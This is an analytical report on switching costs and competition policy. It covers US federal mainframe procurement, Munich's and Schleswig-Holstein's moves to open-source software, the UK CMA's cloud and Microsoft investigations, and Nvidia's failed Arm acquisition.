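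Comparing offices that had an IBM 1400 with offices that had an IBM 360 helps isolate the effect of compatibility, because both groups had the same supplier. If offices had returned to IBM out of habit or trust, both groups should have done so. Only the 360 offices, which could keep their programs, returned more often than chance, which is good evidence that compatibility mattered.

The evidence is not conclusive, because offices did not end up with old machines at random. IBM launched the 360 in 1964, so an office that still had only a 1400 ten years later had already passed up the chance to upgrade. It may have had simpler needs or less interest in IBM.

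Once the model accounted for whether an office had any equipment from a maker, the amount it had hardly affected its choice. If each extra program added to the cost of leaving, offices with more equipment should have been more likely to stay with the same maker. Greenstein suggests that most of the cost may have been a one-time expense, such as learning an operating system, that was about the same for small and large offices. Another possibility is that switching costs mattered less than agencies claimed.

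### How federal dependence on mainframe makers eased

IBM's share of the general-purpose mainframes in federal offices fell from about 40% in 1971 to 28% in 1983. This share is based on the number of machines, not dollars, so it falls when an agency replaces several small IBM computers with one large one.

Smaller computers changed the market more than the tenders did. Of the 296 general-purpose systems that federal agencies bought in 1972, three came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a maker of smaller machines. Between 1980 and 1983, DEC supplied 183 of the 720 they bought. According to Washington Technology's *The history of technology procurement* (1996), the government had 12,190 computers of all kinds in 1979. DEC had made 2,992 of them and IBM 1,179. Of the 7,818 smaller computers in use, 64% had cost less than $50,000. Many of these machines were used for new work, so the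 buyer had no old programs to convert and could choose any maker.

Greenstein's results suggest that the buying rules account for only part of the change. He thought bias and incompatibility both probably hurt IBM, and that incompatibility mattered more. His account does not explain why private companies, which had also bought the 1400 series, mostly stayed with IBM. Federal offices may have kept their old machines longer, but the study has no data on private offices to test this.

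The study also recorded who won each contract, but not the price. In Cabral and Greenstein's example, a tender that ignores conversion costs saves the most money at offices that stay with their existing supplier. A rule to ignore those costs could therefore have saved the government a great deal without changing any supplier, and Greenstein's data would not show the savings.

Agencies could also avoid the tender. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that an agency's decision to invite bids depended on the value of the purchase, the number of makers that could compete for it, and the agency's experience with its existing supplier.

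Congress repealed the Brooks Act in February 1996. According to Nextgov's *Clinger-Cohen and the end of the Brooks Act* (2016), agencies could then buy computers without GSA's approval. By then many federal employees worked on personal computers, which many companies made but which mostly ran Microsoft's software. Agencies could easily switch computer makers, but not operating systems.

### Munich's decision to leave Windows

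On 16 June 2004 Munich's city council decided to move its desktop computers to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. It relied on a study by the consulting firm Unilog from 2002 and 2003, according to Interoperable Europe's *LiMux IT evolution*, a page on an EU portal. From the start of the project, called LiMux, the city knew that it would have to adapt or rebuild many of its programs and that it needed their suppliers to cooperate.

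The rollout took until 2013. The city put its own version of Linux on the machines of about 14,800 of its 29,000 users, as Silicon UK's *Munich Approves €49.3m Windows 10 Migration Plan* reports. The rest kept Windows, mostly because they needed programs or equipment that worked only with it. More than 15,000 users used LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office.

Estimates of the cost differed:

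- In 2012 the mayor at the time, Christian Ude, put the savings on licences at more than €4 million.
- Ubuntu, whose version of Linux Munich had adapted, put the cost of the whole project at €23 million by August 2013. It compared this with an estimated €34 million for moving to Windows 7 and a new version of Microsoft Office.
- Neowin's *Munich authorities considering a return to Windows after a decade on Linux* puts the cost at more than €30 million.
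- Microsoft used a study of its own to dispute the savings but never published it, according to It's FOSS's *Munich Is Ditching Linux For Purely Political Reasons*, a post on a pro-Linux blog.

The largest claimed saving depends on the €34 million estimate for a purchase the city never made. The €23 million and the €30 million may also cover different years or different items. None of these sources is neutral enough to settle whether the city saved money, though there is no sign in the published figures that Linux was much more expensive.

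### The vote to return

Dieter Reiter, who became mayor in 2014, favoured a return to Windows. The city commissioned a report from consultants including Accenture, a Microsoft partner, which recommended giving staff the option of Windows and Microsoft Office. The council voted in February 2017 to prepare the change and approved it that November. The Social Democrats and the conservative CSU voted in favour, and the opposition, including the Greens and the liberal FDP, voted against. The city expected to pay €49.3 million to put Windows 10 on 29,000 computers, or about €1,700 each, as part of an €89 million overhaul of its IT.

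Supporters of the return gave these reasons:

- **Two systems.** Reiter called it "completely uneconomic" to run two operating systems, as Engadget's *Munich ends its long-running love affair with Linux* (2017) reports. By then about 40% of users had Windows machines, according to The Register's *Munich council* (2017).
- **Missing programs.** A Social Democrat on the council, Anne Hübner, estimated that about half of the 800 or so programs the city needed didn't run on Linux, and that many others needed workarounds. Slashdot's *Munich Council* reprints this part of The Register's report.
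- **Other offices.** Kristina Frank, a CSU councillor, told The Register that the city had had huge difficulties communicating with other authorities. She also said that the city had to develop everything itself, which left its IT 10 to 15 years behind the market.
- **Staff complaints.** Employees reported trouble with printing, viewing and editing documents.

Karl-Heinz Schneider, who ran the city's IT company, rejected the technical reasons for the decision. He called it political and said the city had already resolved the complaints (Softpedia, 2017). Only a minority of the staff who complained thought Windows would solve their problems. Some critics also suspected a link to Microsoft's decision to move its German headquarters to Munich, a rumour that It's FOSS repeats but could not confirm.

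Both sides were probably partly right. The city could fix faults in its own Linux version, as Schneider maintained, but it could not make an outside company rewrite a program that only worked on Windows. As long as one important program needed Windows, Munich had to keep some Windows machines and staff to maintain them, so anyone who wanted a single system had to choose Windows. A city that had moved 95% of its programs might have made the same choice, though it would have been easier to argue against.

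### Schleswig-Holstein since 2024

Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, took a different route, replacing office programs and email first and leaving the operating system for later. In April 2024 its government made LibreOffice the standard on about 25,000 workstations, as reported in heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein drives forward the widespread use of open source*. The full plan covers 60,000 computers, according to *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*, Niemeyer's (2026) interview with the responsible minister, Dirk Schrödter.

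By late 2025 the state had moved almost 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice. The rest still needed Microsoft Word or Excel because specialist programs depended on them. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on the switch, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. On those figures the spending would pay for itself in about seven months. Slides that Schrödter presented in 2026 assign the €15 million to 2025, so the correct year is unclear.

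The comparison also leaves out what the state spent before 2026 and the time its staff lost. If each of about 30,000 employees lost one working day, at €300 a day, that would cost another €9 million. Kianusch Stender, a Social Democrat in the state parliament, argued that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. Even so, if the licence savings continue, they would cover the cost of several lost days per employee within a few years.

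### The email problems of 2025

*German State Fully Adopts Open-Source Email Solutions, Replaces Microsoft Exchange and Outlook* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the state moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to the open-source products Open-Xchange and Thunderbird between April and October 2025. In August and September many employees found the calendar unacceptably slow at times.

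In Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), Schrödter explained the cause to three parliamentary committees. To spare employees from sorting their old data, the state had copied all of it, including years-old calendar entries, many with documents attached. The new system already held more than 9 million entries, and the state expected almost 14 million. The suppliers had divided the data among the databases in a way that could not cope with this load, though ordinary email kept working. The suppliers changed the design over several evenings in September, and the state postponed some moves, including those of police units.

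Schrödter was responsible for the project he describes, and the FDP blamed the government in an urgent motion in parliament that month. But his account is specific about the fault and the repair, and the state finished moving the mailboxes a few weeks later.

Other gaps lasted longer. In October 2025 the state removed most copies of Office 2016, including the note-taking program OneNote, whose replacement lacked some of its functions. According to *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2025), the government's answer to an FDP member, the state allowed 55 OneNote licences to continue until the end of 2026, 45 for two police offices and 10 for the interior ministry. Each office had to show how it would stop using the program by then.

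In September 2026 heise online (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the State Chancellery, the head of government's office, had moved from Windows to Linux, a small number compared with 60,000 computers. In October ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported a study in which 49% of state employees rated the change positively. By then the state had switched office and email software in most places.

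Schleswig-Holstein may avoid Munich's fate because it is less isolated. Frank complained that Munich had to develop everything itself. Schleswig-Holstein instead buys products that other customers also use and pay to improve. According to Schrödter's letter, eight German states run statewide Open-Xchange systems, and the French government uses the software too. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, another northern state, announced in 2026 that it would also leave Microsoft and eventually move more than 50,000 employees, according to Tageblatt's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern verabschiedet sich von Microsoft* (2026). Bavaria, however, planned to use Microsoft's cloud services, according to the magazine c't (2025).

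Schleswig-Holstein has not yet reached the point where Munich gave up. Munich also moved about half its users, and the remaining Windows programs caused the most trouble. Schleswig-Holstein still has to deal with its tax administration, the specialist programs that need Word or Excel, and nearly all its Windows computers.

### Which of these costs a tender rule can reduce

The costs of leaving a supplier came from similar sources in all three cases, but a buyer can't reduce them all in the same way.

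| Source of cost | Federal mainframes | Munich | Schleswig-Holstein | What a tender could require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Written for one maker's machines | About half of 800 did not run on Linux | About 20% of workplaces need Word or Excel | That new programs run on several systems |
| File formats and stored data | Data to convert along with the programs | Trouble viewing and editing documents | Up to 14 million calendar entries to move | Open formats and a complete export |
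| Staff skills | Retraining on a new operating system | Complaints about everyday tasks | Half of staff not positive about the change | Training as part of the price |
| Links to other offices | Little sign of this in Greenstein's study | Difficulty communicating with other authorities | Tax offices follow a timetable shared with other states | Little, unless the offices buy together |

Programs are the largest cost in each case, and a tender can do the most to limit that cost before the programs are written. A city that buys a program for parking permits can require it to run in any web browser, which might add a little to the price. If the city waits ten years to ask, it has to pay for a new program. In slides for a Swiss audience, Schrödter (2025) listed the makers of specialist programs among the main obstacles. He proposed remedies including a legal priority for open source in public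 purchasing and better use of the public sector's buying power.

The Brooks Act's tenders mostly decided who supplied the next machine. Opening them to every maker did not make old programs easier to move, and the cost of moving them returned with each new contract. Having several makers of compatible machines would have helped more. Amdahl sold mainframes that could run IBM's programs, so an agency could switch to it without converting anything. But Brooks's committee refused to let GSA treat a tender as fully competitive if only makers of IBM-compatible machines could bid, because it did not want IBM to set the standard. That may have kept more makers in business, but it also favoured competition between incompatible machines, where switching costs the most. In Greenstein's inventories, federal agencies bought only ten Amdahl systems between 1972 and 1983.

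File formats are easier to regulate, since a contract can require an open format and the right to export all data. Schleswig-Holstein made the open document format its standard in the 2024 decision that introduced LibreOffice. Format rules have limits, though. The state could export all its calendar data from Microsoft's system but had difficulty importing it into the new one. An open format also doesn't help much if the other authorities still send Microsoft files.

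Employees need training to use a new program, and a tender can include that cost in the comparison of bids. Counting the full cost favours the existing supplier, as it did with conversion costs in the 1970s. Ignoring it gets a better price only if the buyer is prepared to switch. Schleswig-Holstein's threat to leave is more believable now that its offices have removed Microsoft Office.

Tenders also work poorly when products are bundled. In May 2026 the city of Zurich published a study of whether openDesk, a set of open-source office programs, could replace Microsoft 365 (Stadt Zürich, 2026). The city concluded that a quick replacement was impossible, partly because its licences also cover services that manage its computers and phones. If it switched to a competitor that offers only email and documents, it would need other products for the rest. Microsoft's bundles are also an issue in the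 CMA's inquiries. A buyer can ask for a separate price for each part, but a single city can't make Microsoft sell the parts separately. Nor can a single agency make a supplier sell an AI model without the cloud service that comes with it.

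## Microsoft and Amazon in the United Kingdom's cloud and software inquiries

A competition authority can sometimes change a supplier's terms for every customer in a country, even when there is no merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market and order changes to it, and since January 2025 it has also been able to set rules for individual technology firms. In July 2025, its inquiry into cloud computing, where Microsoft and Amazon lead, found that competition was not working well. The CMA then accepted promises from both companies about their cloud services and opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software.

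### How few cloud customers leave

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the summary of its final decision, covers two kinds of service. Infrastructure services are the processing, storage and networking that customers rent instead of buying their own machines. Platform services are tools for building and running applications on that infrastructure. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on the two in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The CMA calculated market shares for the UK and the European Economic Area together:

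| Provider | Infrastructure, 2024 | Platform, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Microsoft's share of cloud infrastructure has grown since 2020, while AWS's has fallen. Both companies have earned well above their cost of capital for years. A newcomer would have to spend heavily on data centres and could recover little of the money if it failed. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above the competitive level, but it did not estimate how much they actually overpay.

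Less than 1% of customers change provider each year. That doesn't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay, and Greenstein faced the same difficulty with federal mainframes. The CMA bases its case for lock-in on the obstacles it found and on the many customers who told it that the costs of switching or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits. Large customers are more likely to use more than one cloud, but even they spend most of their money with one provider.

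One obstacle to switching providers is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. If the fee were 5p per gigabyte, a software firm with 20 terabytes of data would pay £1,000 to move it all, and a film archive with 1,000 terabytes would pay £50,000. If each spent £100,000 a year on cloud services, the fee would be 1% of the firm's yearly bill and half of the archive's. The CMA found that egress fees most affect small customers and those that store a lot of data.

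The technical obstacles are harder to remove. Each provider's services have their own features and interfaces, so a program written for one often needs changes to run on another. Staff who know one cloud may not know another, and moving data between clouds takes time. In the earlier two-year example, a switching cost of 30 let the supplier charge 90. If the egress fee accounts for 3 of the 30 and technical work for the rest, abolishing the fee lowers the price only to 87.

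The CMA cleared two other practices that smaller competitors often criticise. It found that rivals can profitably compete against discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending. It also found that free credits for new customers were not harming competition, though they might if they grew.

### What Microsoft charges rival clouds

Many companies use programs that need Microsoft software such as Windows Server or the database SQL Server. These companies can run the software on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or rent it from AWS or Google, which pay Microsoft for it. The CMA found that AWS and Google can pay more for some of these products than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers.

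Suppose a machine costs 60 to provide on either cloud, and Microsoft charges Azure customers 40 for the software but charges AWS 50. The customer pays 100 on Azure, while AWS must charge 110 to cover its costs. AWS can win only customers who value its service at least 10 more than Azure's. This is partial foreclosure, the same harm that the Commission feared from Broadcom's treatment of Marvell. Here, however, there was no merger to review, because Microsoft developed its cloud itself.

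Microsoft also withholds some products from AWS and Google, and in most cases customers cannot use licences they already own on those clouds. The CMA found that customers used certain products far more on Azure than elsewhere, and attributed the gap at least partly to the licence terms. Some of the gap may exist because Microsoft's software works well on Azure. Microsoft and AWS both objected to the report, according to IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

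AI played a small part in these findings. Only a few customers, mostly AI developers, rented the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the CMA did not think this put much pressure on prices for ordinary cloud services. AI tools also had little influence on which cloud other customers chose, though the CMA expected their influence to grow.

### Public-sector buyers

Microsoft and AWS also appear to be the largest cloud suppliers to the British public sector. The CMA noted that government policy already requires competitive tenders, and suggested only that the government monitor the results and spread good practice. But smaller cloud companies saw public purchasing as a barrier, and some argued that public bodies did not tender contracts fairly, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*.

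The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, estimates that Microsoft's licensing practices cost the public sector about £60 million a year. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) notes that the estimate is not a CMA finding. The Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group whose members include Google, cites it in its case against Microsoft.

A tender does little to lower the wholesale price that Microsoft charges rival clouds for its software. A hospital can invite bids from three cloud providers, but if its patient records run on SQL Server, Microsoft influences the price of all three. Even a very large buyer could not change the wholesale price through its own contract, because that price is agreed between Microsoft and the other bidders.

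### What a designation allows

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, rather than ordering remedies itself. The group argued that rules for named firms would be easier to adjust as the market changed and less likely to clash with European law.

Under the Act, the CMA can designate a company for a particular digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The company must also have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA has nine months to decide, and a designation lasts five years. Unlike the German case against Facebook, designation doesn't require proof of abuse. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s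 business software ecosystem* (2026) describes designation as a step that makes measures possible but assumes no wrongdoing.

A designation lets the CMA set "conduct requirements" but does not impose any by itself. These are binding rules for the designated company, for example on fair terms or on how its products must work with competitors' products. After a further investigation, the CMA can also order larger changes, including the sale of a business. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

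The Act also requires designated companies, unlike most others, to tell the CMA before they complete a purchase worth at least £25 million that takes their stake in a business with UK links above 15%, 25% or 50%. The CMA would therefore hear in advance about small acquisitions, though it would still need a theory of harm to stop one.

By autumn 2025 the CMA had designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. According to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, the CMA imposed its first three conduct requirements on Google's search business in June 2026. It accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google to address some of its concerns about mobile platforms.

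### The promises of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the CMA announced that it would not open investigations into cloud services for the time being. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) details the changes that Microsoft and AWS had each offered. Doug Gurr, the CMA's chair and a former head of Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision.

Both companies promised to waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a UK customer switches, even if the customer moves only one service. They promised to charge customers who use several clouds no more than cost for moving data between those clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to give customers and competitors a way to request technical information.

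The companies' commitments to the CMA are not legally binding, but both companies agreed to write the rules on fees into their contracts with UK customers, so a customer could sue over a breach. AWS did this at once through an addendum that applies automatically, and Microsoft promised to do it within two months. Large customers might use that right, but a small one is unlikely to go to court over a few thousand pounds. A competitor that never won the customer has no rights under the contract.

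The changes were smaller than they appear, because the three biggest providers had already introduced programmes that waived fees for customers who left. Microsoft's existed by March 2024, and its new promise lengthened the free period from 60 days to 180 and extended it to customers who leave only in part. Even 180 days may be too short for the hardest moves, since large VMware customers expected theirs to take more than a year.

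### The EU Data Act

Much of what the companies offered in Britain was already law in the European Union. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives business customers a right to switch cloud provider. The Act as adopted in 2023 caps the notice a customer must give at two months and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. A provider that can show the 30-day deadline is technically impossible may take up to seven months, and the customer can also extend the period once. Infrastructure providers must take reasonable steps to help the customer reach comparable results on the new service. Other providers must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format.

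Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for switching, but no more than it costs them. After that date, switching must be free. Providers can still charge at cost when a customer uses two clouds side by side, and can enforce penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

| | UK promises of March 2026 | EU Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Microsoft and AWS | Nearly all cloud providers with EU customers |
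| Egress fee on leaving | None for at least 180 days | At most cost, then none from 12 January 2027 |
| Egress fee between clouds in use | At most cost | At most cost |
| Enforcement | Customers, through their contracts | National authorities, as well as customers |
| Microsoft's licence charges to rival clouds | Not covered | No specific rule |

The European law has helped some British customers indirectly. Microsoft introduced its cost-price rule for ordinary transfers in both the UK and the EU in September 2025, when the law took effect. However, the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* records that IBM's cost-price rate would not apply to UK customers. AWS customers in Britain got a contractual right to cost-price transfers only with the 2026 addendum.

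Neither system does much about the technical work of switching. The Data Act relies on standards that European bodies still have to develop, and both companies promised to extend the benefits of relevant EU standards to the UK. Schleswig-Holstein's calendar problems show how much can go wrong even when a customer has a complete export of its data.

### The dispute over voluntary promises

The CMA's main argument for accepting promises was that they would bring changes sooner than a formal investigation. It opened its investigation of Google's search business in January 2025 and imposed the first conduct requirements 17 months later. On the same timetable, a cloud investigation opened in April 2026 would have produced binding rules in about September 2027, while several of the companies' changes took effect immediately. The CMA also said it could still use its formal powers if the promises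 failed. Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

The inquiry made its recommendation in July 2025. If the CMA had opened the investigations that August, the first rules could have arrived by about January 2027. The voluntary route therefore looked fast partly because eight months of talks had delayed any rules.

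The most direct critic was Civo, a British cloud company that competes with both Microsoft and Amazon and would gain from stricter rules. In IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, its chief executive, Mark Boost, said that arrangements outside the formal regime would have no real impact. He also objected that the CMA had left AWS out altogether. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes expected the decision to raise doubts about whether the CMA was using its new powers enough.

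Microsoft's licence charges are the critics' best evidence. The CMA found in July 2025 that the charges harmed competition, but later reported no material progress on them. Concessions on egress fees are small when European law already limits those fees, while the licence terms may be helping Microsoft win cloud customers. Microsoft may also sincerely believe that its terms are fair. Either way, talks produced results where the companies had little to lose, and the CMA gave the lack of progress on licensing as one reason to investigate Microsoft formally.

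### What has happened to the cloud promises since

On 16 October 2026 the CMA published an update on what Microsoft and Amazon had delivered, and concluded that they could do more. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026), updated the day before, lists direct connections to Google's and Oracle's clouds. The connection to Azure was still in public preview, a trial stage, though both companies had planned the connection for the summer. Amazon also reports new tools for managing security and applications across several clouds, an area where the CMA had asked for more in March.

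On 19 November the CMA asked cloud developers for evidence on identity and access management and on Kubernetes, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Identity and access management rules set which people and programs may do what. A company might have thousands of these rules, and they are written differently for each cloud. A mistake in rewriting them for a new cloud could lock out staff or expose data. Kubernetes is an open-source system for running applications on many machines. It works on every large cloud, so in theory an application can move easily, but in practice developers often connect it to one provider's storage, networking and identity services.

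These subjects are closer to the main costs of switching than egress fees are. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce those costs by saving some of the engineering work of moving between clouds. Testing would still take time, and a company may hesitate to let an agent rewrite the rules that protect its data.

### Microsoft's business software and Copilot

The CMA opened its investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. It covers Windows, Office, related products and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Copilot uses models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large stake. On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft for five activities: personal computer operating systems, office software suites, security software, server operating systems and databases. More than a million UK businesses and public bodies use the products, according to Salvador (2026), in *UK regulator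 proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*.

The CMA is concerned that Microsoft could use its strength in office software to win customers for its AI tools, so it plans to study whether other AI companies compete with Copilot on equal terms (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). In response to the CMA's first call for comments, one AI supplier complained that many Microsoft licences include Copilot Chat at no extra charge (Anonymous provider of AI services, 2026).

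Suppose an employer values Copilot Chat at 25 per employee and a competitor's assistant at 30, and the competitor charges 10. Copilot Chat comes with the Office licence, so the employer gains 25 by using it and only 20 by buying the competitor's assistant. It therefore keeps Copilot Chat even though it prefers the other product. If Microsoft sold Copilot Chat separately for 10 and took 10 off the licence, the employer would switch. But separating the two could leave customers worse off if Microsoft kept the licence price the same and charged extra for Copilot Chat.

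The think tank ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) argued that Microsoft clearly has no substantial power in AI assistants. That is probably right, given the popularity of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but it doesn't answer a concern about Office. It suggests that the harm hasn't happened yet, so the CMA would be acting on a prediction, as in a merger review.

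Microsoft (2026) told the CMA in June that it faced vigorous competition. In reply to the October proposal, it said that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them, according to EconoTimes. It also said that the proposal was too broad and that the CMA should not treat commercial success as proof of entrenched power. The last point is fair, but the cloud inquiry had better evidence than market shares. It found that customers were unable or unwilling to switch away from several of these products, and Munich's return to Windows illustrates one reason. Customers also gain little from using an alternative alongside Office if they still pay for the whole bundle.

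Most respondents to the first consultation supported designating Microsoft. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counts 25 organisations in favour. This count is weak evidence for the merits of designation, because companies that would gain from rules on Microsoft had the most reason to respond. Google, one of the supporters, pays the licence charges in dispute.

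If the CMA designates Microsoft, the licence charges will be difficult to regulate. Requiring Microsoft to charge AWS and its own customers the same price would end the disadvantage of 10 in the earlier example. But Microsoft could comply by raising the Azure price from 40 to 50, which would make competition fairer without lowering any customer's price at first. Letting customers use existing licences on any cloud would avoid this problem for those who have already paid, though Microsoft could charge more for new licences.

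The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December 2026 and must decide by 13 February 2027. Google's first conduct requirements came about eight months after its designation. On that schedule, the first binding rules on Microsoft's licence terms would arrive around October 2027, more than two years after the CMA found that they were weakening competition.

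## Nvidia's failed purchase of Arm and its licence from Groq

In September 2020 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed to buy the British processor designer Arm for $40 billion. Authorities in the United States, the UK and the EU raised concerns, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022. It later bought a small software company, Run:ai, and went to court to challenge the European Commission's right to review that purchase. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a deal with Groq, a start-up with competing chips, to license its technology and hire its founder and other leaders, at a reported price of $17 billion to $20 billion. Nvidia did not buy the company or file the deal for review.

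### What Arm licenses

Arm designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in phones, cars and servers. In 2020 it sold no chips and earned its money from licences. Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), the companies' reply to the FTC's lawsuit, describes two kinds of licence. An implementation licence gives the customer a finished CPU design to build into a chip. An architectural licence covers only the instruction set, the list of basic commands that Arm processors carry out, so the customer designs its own CPU.

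Programs built for one instruction set don't run directly on a processor that uses another, so a phone maker that left Arm would need new versions of its software. Mainframe customers had the same problem in the 1970s. Arm has more than a thousand licensees, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon, and many of them compete with one another. All of them could rely on Arm because it didn't compete with them. According to the FTC, people in the industry called Arm the "Switzerland" of semiconductors.

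Most server processors used the x86 instruction set, which effectively only Intel and AMD can use. The CMA's Phase 1 summary, *NVIDIA* (2021), found that other companies that wanted a server processor depended heavily on Arm unless they had their own solution. Arm also supplied nearly all the processor designs for SmartNICs, network cards that take over some of a server's work. The CMA considered the alternatives weak, including RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use for free.

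### The foreclosure theory

The FTC voted 4–0 to sue to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, and announced the suit on 2 December 2021. It argued that Nvidia would control designs its competitors needed to make their own chips. The FTC (2021) expected harm in three markets: processors for driver-assistance systems in cars, SmartNICs, and Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies. Skadden's *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021) quotes the central claim, that Nvidia would probably earn more from extra chip sales than from "continuing to neutrally license" Arm's designs.

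Suppose Arm earns 10 in royalties when a competitor sells a server processor, and Nvidia earns 500 when it sells its own. If Nvidia owns Arm and refuses the competitor a licence, it gains as long as more than 2% of the lost customers switch to Nvidia. Broadcom's position with VMware was the reverse, because it earned far more on the software than on the cards. Arm's designs were cheap compared with the chips that other companies built from them, so Nvidia would have had a much stronger incentive to withhold them.

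Nvidia could have disadvantaged competitors without refusing them a licence, by giving them new designs late, supporting them less well, or steering Arm's research towards features that suited its own products. The FTC also worried about the secrets that licensees share with Arm. They show Arm their unfinished designs so that it can help test and debug them, and they do so because Arm isn't a competing chipmaker. The government made a similar argument about rival insurers' claims data at Change Healthcare. But UnitedHealth's rivals were already buying from a company it owned, whereas Arm's customers had never had to trust a competitor.

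The CMA was also concerned about graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Nvidia already supplied more than 90% of those in data centres. The CMA thought the merged firm could make its GPUs work better with its own Arm-based processors, and worse with other companies' processors, until customers in effect had to buy the two together.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia, SoftBank (Arm's Japanese owner) and Arm replied that the FTC had the incentives backwards. Nvidia sold GPUs, which work alongside CPUs, so it would gain if more companies made good CPUs and CPU prices fell. If, in the example, each processor that a competitor sells brings Nvidia an extra 100 in GPU profit, refusing a licence costs Nvidia 110 and is profitable only if more than 22% of the competitor's customers switch to Nvidia.

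That would have been a high share in 2021, when Nvidia was still developing its first CPU for data centres and most disappointed customers would probably have gone to Intel or AMD. Skadden notes that the public complaint gave no market shares for Nvidia in any of the three markets. The CMA responded that these markets were growing fast, so Nvidia might accept a loss at first to get ahead.

The companies also argued that Arm needed Nvidia because the phone market, Arm's main source of revenue, was saturated. They pointed out that Qualcomm had stopped making Arm-based server processors in 2018 and that Arm's research budget was tiny compared with Intel's.

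To settle the matter, Nvidia offered to set up a separate company with the sole right to license Arm's designs outside China. This company would treat all customers alike, give them new designs at about the same time as Nvidia's own engineers, and keep their secrets behind a firewall. The companies called the offer the best proof of their intentions. It is some evidence of them, because a firm that plans to license widely loses little by promising to. But the commitments covered access to Arm's designs and left open which designs Arm would develop. The FTC had alleged that Arm would drop ideas that conflicted with Nvidia's interests.

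The CMA turned down a similar offer in July 2021. It doubted that anyone could define the required conduct clearly enough, or monitor it, across so many complicated contracts and changing markets. The European Commission later accepted promises from Broadcom, but those protected makers of one kind of server card by letting them reuse working source code, whereas Arm's customers would have needed protection for designs that did not exist yet.

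### How the deal ended

By the end of 2021 Nvidia faced in-depth reviews in Britain and the EU as well as the American lawsuit, and it still lacked approval from China. The trial before the FTC's administrative judge was not due to start until August 2022, almost two years after the companies signed the deal. Nvidia withdrew in February 2022, and SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion Nvidia had paid in advance.

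The FTC said Nvidia's purchase of Arm was the first vertical merger in many years, meaning one between a supplier and its customer, that companies had abandoned during litigation. Objections from several authorities at once, and the delay they caused, were enough to end the deal before any judge ruled on the FTC's theory. The UnitedHealth trial later that year shows how hard the case might have been to win, since the FTC would also have had to prove that a company would misuse a position it did not yet hold.

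### Arm and Nvidia since 2022

SoftBank sold shares in Arm to the public in September 2023 at a price that valued the company at about $54 billion. Amazon was already using its own Arm-based server processor, Graviton, and Microsoft announced one in November 2023 and Google in April 2024. These are the cloud processors that the FTC had wanted to protect. They contradict the merging companies' forecast that Arm could not succeed in data centres alone. They don't prove that Nvidia would have obstructed them, since existing licences would have protected some customers for years.

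Arm has become less neutral. In 2025 SoftBank bought Ampere, which makes Arm-based server processors and so competes with some of Arm's customers. The same year, Arm told investors it was funding its own chips, and Qualcomm reportedly complained to several competition authorities that Arm was restricting access to its technology. Blocking a merger does not oblige the existing owner to keep treating all customers equally.

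Nvidia went ahead with its Arm-based processor, Grace, under an ordinary licence, and sells Grace joined to its GPUs by a very fast connection. This is close to the combination the CMA had worried about. Nvidia could build it without owning Arm because its power over customers came from its GPUs.

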